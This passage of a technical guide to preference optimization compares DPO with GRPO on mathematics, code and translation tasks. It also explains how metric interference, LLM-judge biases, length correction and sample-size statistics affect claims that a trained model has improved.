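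The step weights in Full-Step-DPO differ only mildly from equal weights. If a failed solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the faulty third step gets 42% of the weight instead of an equal share of 33%. The weights add up to 1 for every solution, which makes the gradient smaller for solutions with many steps. Some of the method's stability may come from that scaling.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other ways to judge reasoning steps, such as using tree searches to try many continuations from each step and using stronger language models as judges.

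### Programs and their tests

For code, a passing program is used as the preferred response and a failing one as the dispreferred response. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares pairs generated by the model being trained with pairs from another model. Both models tested did better when trained on their own programs, by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across all four reported scores. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' finding for mathematics, and with the earlier failure of DPO on programs supplied with a dataset.

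If two programs both pass their tests, the faster one can be the preferred response. *CodeDPO* (2024) builds pairs for both correctness and efficiency from programs and tests that the model generates itself.

### Where the checks fall short

A correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. On a four-option question that a model cannot solve, a random guess is right 25% of the time. With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct guess is 90%, and with 30 it is almost 100%. Training would then reward whatever reasoning came before the guess. Pang and colleagues still improved their model on ARC-Challenge, so the method can work despite some of this noise. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice problems from their data, and Lai and colleagues had people or GPT-4 filter out wrong steps that led to right answers.

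Tests for code can be too weak to tell good programs from bad ones, especially if a language model writes them. *DSTC* (2024) reports label accuracy in a baseline dataset of generated code. The preferred program was correct in 45.1% of pairs and the dispreferred one in 23.1%, but only 26.2% of pairs had a correct preferred program and an incorrect dispreferred one. These figures imply that about 4% of pairs were the wrong way round, and that in about 70% both programs were correct or both were incorrect. The paper's selection method reduced the 70% share to 36.9%.

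The third problem is that a check provides no pair when all samples pass or all fail. If each of n samples is correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one usable pair is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one sample is correct | 8 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 79% |

Pairs therefore become scarcer as the model improves. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. They made the sampling more random in later rounds to get more wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics problems in each batch.

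*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that KTO can use some of these leftover samples because it learns from single labels. For problems the model never solves, developers need easier versions, more samples or a solution from elsewhere.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

Since DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning on checked answers has taken over much of this work, often with GRPO. In the form Lanchantin and colleagues use, a solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all solutions sampled for the same problem. With three correct solutions out of eight, the average is 0.375, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.625 and each incorrect one −0.375.

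GRPO's first update is closely related to DPO's. When the policy still equals the reference model, DPO on all 15 pairs raises the average log-probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the incorrect ones by equal amounts. GRPO does the same, because its total weight on the three correct solutions (3 × 0.625) equals its total weight on the five incorrect ones (5 × 0.375). The methods weight problems differently, however. GRPO's update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct samples, so problems that the model solves half the time count most. DPO initially gives every problem with a usable pair the same weight. Neither method learns from problems where all samples pass or all fail, because DPO has no usable pairs and GRPO's advantages are zero.

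Lanchantin and colleagues compared the two methods by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with each, using the same mathematics problems and answer checker. They varied how often the copy of the model that writes solutions received the latest weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO, samples from the starting model only | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
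| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, new weights every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Training on fresh samples clearly improved results over offline DPO, while online DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well. This is good evidence that much of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from sampling during training. The experiment used only one model of moderate size, so the result may not hold for models that reason at much greater length.

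Training on pairs still has practical advantages. A DPO update needs only two solutions per problem in memory, whereas GRPO uses the whole group. DPO also worked well with samples up to 100 updates old, so many machines can generate solutions in parallel without waiting for new weights.

Training on checked answers complements rather than replaces preference training for chat. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts with a reward model, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat prompts and prompts with checked answers raised it to 57.3% and gave a better ArenaHard result than chat training alone.

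Recent studies often compare GRPO with its variants or with other online methods. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks at how many samples each variant needs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a variant called DAPO averaged 48.4% on six mathematics tests after 7.6 million sampled solutions, while another method, L2RR, averaged 50.9% after 3.0 million.

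*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student model token by token on the student's own solutions. In one setup with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, GRPO reached 17% to 19% accuracy, while distillation reached only 8% to 9% with about twice the computation. Some recent research still trains on preference pairs for mathematics, including *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

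### Explanations and feedback to developers

Tests cannot show whether a programmer will understand a correction. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correct Patches*, studied feedback on faulty code. They took C++ programs that 53 novices had written for three introductory problems and added variants, for a total of 534 programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote feedback on each program along with a corrected version.

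Feedback counted as preferred if the corrected program passed all tests and GPT-4 gave the feedback an average score of at least 4 out of 5 across seven qualities, such as conciseness, completeness and how well it explained each change. All other feedback counted as rejected. This gave 6,284 pairs.

Their method, DPO-F+, also trains a reward model on the pairs and adds its scores to the DPO margin:

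L = −log σ(DPO margin + λ[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

The full loss also has a KL penalty. The printed formula gives clear wins smaller updates, although Fang and colleagues say it gives them larger ones. If the DPO margin is 0 and the reward term is 2, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.5 for a near-tie. The method therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model scores similarly.

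The table shows results for CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. Two experts judged whether the feedback alone named the cause of the fault and a workable fix. In the last row, 200 developers chose the best of three pieces of feedback, making 4,000 choices in total.

| | Before training | DPO | DPO-F+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected program passes the tests at the first attempt | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
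| Experts judge the feedback correct | 50% | 57% | 66% |
| Developers' first choice | 22.6% | 23.1% | 54.3% |

DPO improved both measures of correctness, but developers chose its feedback only slightly more often than the untrained model's. Developers clearly preferred the feedback from DPO-F+, even though most of its corrected programs still failed the tests. The test programs came from the same three problems as the training data, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. After separate training on professional code, DPO-F+ resolved 20 of 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15 for DPO and 6 for the untrained model.

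## Checking that the trained model is better

In the study of feedback on faulty code, GPT-4 helped select the training pairs, but people judged the trained model. Many evaluations use no human judges, so the metric or LLM judge that chose the pairs also grades the result. A higher score alone then doesn't show whether the model improved or learned to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

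### One metric in two roles

Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and both vary equally among the candidates. Choosing high-scoring candidates then raises quality and error by the same amount on average, so a gain of 2 points on the metric includes only 1 point of real quality. A second metric with unrelated errors would correctly show a gain of 1 point, but if its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first metric's errors, it would show 1.6 points.

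Xu and colleagues checked ALMA-R for this problem because they had used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose its training pairs and to grade its translations. They rebuilt the pairs with one metric at a time and repeated the CPO training. The table shows the gains over the original ALMA model.

| Metric that chose the pairs | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
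|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | +3.21 | +1.21 | +1.09 | +2.08 |
| XCOMET | +2.77 | +1.33 | +0.83 | +2.43 |
| Both | +3.08 | +1.29 | +0.93 | +2.37 |

Each metric shows its largest gain when it was used to choose the preference pairs, but 76% to 91% of that gain remains when the other metric was used instead, so the model did not just learn the peculiarities of one metric. The test cannot detect errors that the two metrics share, and they may well share some because both belong to the COMET family. Xu and colleagues also tried BLEURT, a trained metric from outside that family, and report significant improvements on it.

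The paper also argues that metric bias alone does not seem to produce gains, because training on the same pairs with the other methods, DPO and SFT, lowered the scores for translation from English. This evidence is weaker, because a method that learns more from the pairs may also learn more of the metrics' errors.

### Why a second metric is not enough

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metric interference for when the same metric, or a related one, both influences a model's output and evaluates it. Interference is direct when a metric picks among finished translations, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, as in preference optimization on metric-labelled pairs. The researchers expect direct interference to do more damage. They tested one case of each kind, but did not test preference optimization.

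For the indirect case, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. The examples were selected either at random or for having the best scores on one of three quality-estimation metrics. The table shows results for English–Chinese.

| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET-XL | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
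| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| XCOMET-XL | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

All three selections beat random choice on every metric in the table, so filtering probably helped. But each selection scores highest on the metric used to make it, so these scores can't show which filter is best.

In the direct case, a 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidates per sentence. The software scored each candidate with a metric, using the other candidates as references, and kept the one with the highest average score. When the metric was COMET, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21 and BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. A COMET gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this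 estimate is probably too high under interference, when the same metric is used to choose the translations and to evaluate them.

In a sentence-by-sentence comparison, selecting translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, a metric that counts matching character sequences. Selecting with COMET inflated them only slightly more. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75, and most trained translation metrics use similar data and architectures. The BLEURT result for ALMA-R is therefore helpful but not independent confirmation.

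LLM judges showed the same weakness. When Prometheus 2, an LLM judge, selected the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Pombal and colleagues cite Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2024), who found similar problems with CPO, a preference optimization method.

Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the affected system's COMET score. They train a small statistical model to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence, and replace the system's real score with the prediction. To test this, they measured how well each metric's comparisons of systems matched human judgments, with 1 as a perfect match. Across all systems, the correction and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. When only strong systems were included, the correction scored 0.685 and uncorrected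 COMET scored 0.678. XCOMET scored 0.820 and 0.648 on the same two tests, so switching to it would have made the evaluation slightly worse. Adding more metrics improved the correction, but none of these methods replaces human judgment.

### The human test of ALMA-R

Xu and colleagues had people rate translations by ALMA and ALMA-R. They took 400 of the 1,875 Chinese sentences in a WMT test set, with one English translation from each model. Four bilingual speakers each rated the translations of 100 sentences, without knowing which model had written which. On the scale, 0 meant nonsense, 4 meant that most of the meaning was there with minor faults, and 6 meant perfect.

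ALMA-R averaged 5.16 and ALMA 4.86. The published win rates, 77.8% and 62.5%, add up to more than 100% because they count ties as wins for both models. ALMA-R won 37.5% of the comparisons outright, ALMA won 22.2%, and 40.3% were ties. That is about 150 wins to 89. If the models were equally good, a lead this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

This is good evidence of a real improvement in translation from Chinese into English. However, each sentence had only one rater, so we don't know whether other raters would agree. The test also covered only one of ten translation directions, and that direction was not typical. ALMA-R gained 2.76 points on KIWI-XXL for Chinese into English, but between 0.24 and 0.78 for the other four directions into English. No one rated ALMA-R against GPT-4, so the claim that the two are equally good depends only on automatic metrics.

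### Human and automatic rankings

Automatic metrics and human judges can rank translation systems differently. In the 2024 WMT competition, one system used COMET, an automatic metric, to choose among its own candidate translations. Pombal and colleagues report that it came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgment.

The following year, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led that ranking in all but one language pair. In the final results, published in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators placed it considerably lower than the best systems, although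 it was still the best in the category with restrictions on model size and data. Metric interference would produce such a gap between the automatic and human rankings, but the rankings alone don't prove that it did.

Some metric biases may come from how researchers test metrics. A good translation preserves the meaning of the source (adequacy) and reads fluently. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that WMT's standard test of metrics gives too much weight to adequacy, so metrics with the same bias look better than they should. One such metric is a large CometKiwi model from the same family as KIWI-XXL. A policy trained on preference pairs from a metric with this bias could lose some fluency, and a related metric might not detect the loss.

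Some developers have stopped relying on these metrics. In *North Small Translate* (September 2026), Cohere wrote that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. It instead asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate adequacy and fluency separately, without reference translations. Cohere was evaluating its own product, and its results depend on how reliable GPT-5.6 Sol is as a judge.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), another automatic evaluator gave human post-edits an average rank of 1.3 among the competing systems, and gave translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The post-edits may be that much better, or the evaluator may give higher scores to some feature of machine-written text that post-editors leave in place. The paper leaves this question to the official human evaluation.

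### Better translations with lower scores

A metric can also fail to show an improvement. Dhaipule and colleagues calculated BLEU and COMET for their English–Hindi models, using translators' post-edits as references. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of segments that passed all seven of the LLM judge's checks.

| | BLEU | COMET | Passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
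| Before training | 37.41 | 83.59 | – |
| SFT on post-edits | 45.82 | 83.65 | +1.8 |
| DPO | 39.07 | 83.83 | −0.4 |
| APO-Down with the anchor | 41.04 | 83.10 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.37 | 82.86 | +14.9 |

SFT gained 8.4 BLEU points but hardly raised the share of fully acceptable segments. StalePO raised that share the most but had the lowest BLEU and COMET scores of all the models tested. Much of this reversal comes from the references, which were post-edits. SFT trains the model to reproduce post-edits, so its output resembles the references. The company's style guide required everyday words such as एंटर, borrowed from the English "enter", but the post-edits used the formal दर्ज, so BLEU counts the required word as a mismatch.

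The comparison between SFT and StalePO depends on the LLM judge, because professional translators compared only StalePO with the untrained model. Their overall result was close to the judge's, but the gain in fluency they found was more than twice as large as the judge's. The judge's overall figure therefore seems more reliable than its breakdown, although the translators saw fewer than half of the segments.

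ALMA-R's BLEU score also fell. Its average for translation from English dropped from 31.87 to 27.03, while its COMET-22 score, which uses the same references, rose from 87.00 to 87.74. Xu and colleagues recommend against using BLEU for strong systems because a good translation can be worded in many ways. They point to a competition winner that scored 64 BLEU on Czech–English, 17 points more than GPT-4, but scored lower than GPT-4 on the reference-free metrics. They suspect that its training data closely resembled the test set.

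A fall in BLEU still deserves attention. When Pombal and colleagues used COMET to choose the translations, BLEU fell by about 4 points and COMET rose, much as with ALMA-R. The same pattern can therefore come from better translations with unusual wording or from exploiting a metric. Reading the sentences on which the two metrics disagree most can quickly show which is more likely.

### LLM judges

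In summarization and dialogue, evaluators usually ask an LLM judge which of two outputs is better. The original DPO experiments checked this practice against human judgments on Reddit summaries. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared summaries from three models with PPO's best summaries. GPT-4 judged the same pairs using two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked for conciseness.

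| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the conciseness prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, conciseness prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
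| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

On the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This supports using GPT-4 in place of an additional rater, but it does not make the win rate accurate. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 ranked DPO below PPO, while people ranked it above. The researchers had noticed that this prompt favoured longer and more repetitive summaries, so they used the conciseness prompt for their main results.

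The simple prompt gave the less accurate win rate for DPO but the higher agreement on single pairs. This can happen because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. If a judge disagrees with people on 30 of 100 pairs, 15 in each direction, its win rate still matches theirs. If about 20 of those disagreements favoured PPO and 10 favoured DPO, DPO's win rate would fall from 58% to about 47%. Evaluators therefore need to compare win rates as well as agreement when they test a judge against people.

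Judges also make plain mistakes. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO dialogue model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The reply in the dataset was "11", which GPT-4 preferred and called accurate. A judge that prefers brevity could reasonably mark down the rambling, but a program that checks the sum would have rejected "11".

### Length-controlled win rates

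Asking for conciseness is one way to reduce a preference for long answers. AlpacaEval 2 uses a statistical correction instead. It fits a model of the judge's choices that, in simplified form, is

P(new model wins) = σ(a + b · t + c)

Here a is the general difference between the two models, t depends on the difference in length between their answers, and c adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. After fitting the values, the software sets the length term b · t to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts. This estimates how often the new model would win if both answers had the same length.

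In an invented example, a prompt has a = 0.2, b · t = 0.6 and c = 0. The predicted win rate is 69% with the length term and 55% without it, so most of the apparent lead comes from length.

The length correction makes it harder to gain points by padding answers, but it may also remove part of the advantage that some long answers earn by containing more useful information. It doesn't correct for other features that can mislead a judge, such as headings or a confident tone. In translation, the source text largely determines the right length, so comparing output lengths directly is simpler.

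### Tests that are new and hard enough

A model can also score well because it was trained on the test data. Xu and colleagues left TowerInstruct, a competing model, out of their comparison on the WMT 2022 test set because its developers had trained it on that data. Cohere tested its translation model on the WMT 2026 test set, which appeared after the company had finished the model.

Strong systems are hard to tell apart on an easy test. *North Small Translate* describes an older multilingual test, WMT24++, as mostly solved by the best systems. For the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how hard each text would be to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. Human reference translations were among the winners in only six of 15 language pairs, so similarity to a reference is not a reliable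 goal for the best systems.

### How many judgments are enough

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. If the judgments are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate p from n judgments is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 58% and 272 judgments, this gives 52% to 64%. DPO's lead is probably real, but it could be very small.

The judgments were not quite independent, because most pairs had two volunteer judges. The two agreed 65% of the time, against 51% expected by chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The 272 judgments are therefore equivalent to about 212 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 51% and 65%. For the same number of judgments, one rater on each of many prompts is usually better than several raters on a few, though a second rater on part of the sample is useful for measuring agreement. The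 WMT 2026 human evaluation followed a similar pattern, with 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems and more than one annotation for 19% of the translated segments, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

The next table shows roughly how many independent comparisons, excluding ties, an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
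|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

How ties are counted can change a win rate as much as a better model can. In the human test of ALMA-R, the win rate is 63% if ties are left out, 58% if each tie counts as half a win, and 78% if each tie counts as a full win for both models. Readers can compare win rates from two studies only if both report how they counted ties.

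Testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints that are all as good as the baseline, with 272 separate comparisons for each. The highest win rate will be about 56% on average, by luck alone. Dhaipule and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings and checkpoints on a validation set and using the test set only for the final results.

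These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of prompts and raters. Training again on the same data can produce a noticeably different model. The published uncertainty for StalePO, 0.4 points, doesn't include this variation between training runs, because it comes only from generating the translations five times with the same model.

### A checklist

1. Before training, write down what should improve and what must not get worse, such as accuracy, safety or length.
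2. Set aside test prompts that no stage of training has used. Include difficult ones and, if possible, texts that are newer than the model.
3. Choose β, the checkpoint and other settings on a separate validation set.
4. List every metric, reward model and LLM judge that influenced the training data, the training or the choice of outputs. Do not treat higher scores from these or closely related graders as proof of improvement.
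5. Compare the trained model with the starting model and with SFT on the preferred responses.
6. Use tests, known answers or error counts where the task allows it. If two measures disagree, read the outputs on which they differ most.
7. Use an LLM judge from a different family than the trained model and the judge that labelled the pairs. Randomize the order of the outputs, and check the judge's win rate against people's on a sample.
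8. Report output lengths next to win rates.
9. Have people compare outputs without knowing which model wrote them, in every language direction or task for which you claim an improvement.
10. Report the number of prompts, the number of raters per prompt, the treatment of ties and a confidence interval. If the budget allows, train the model more than once.
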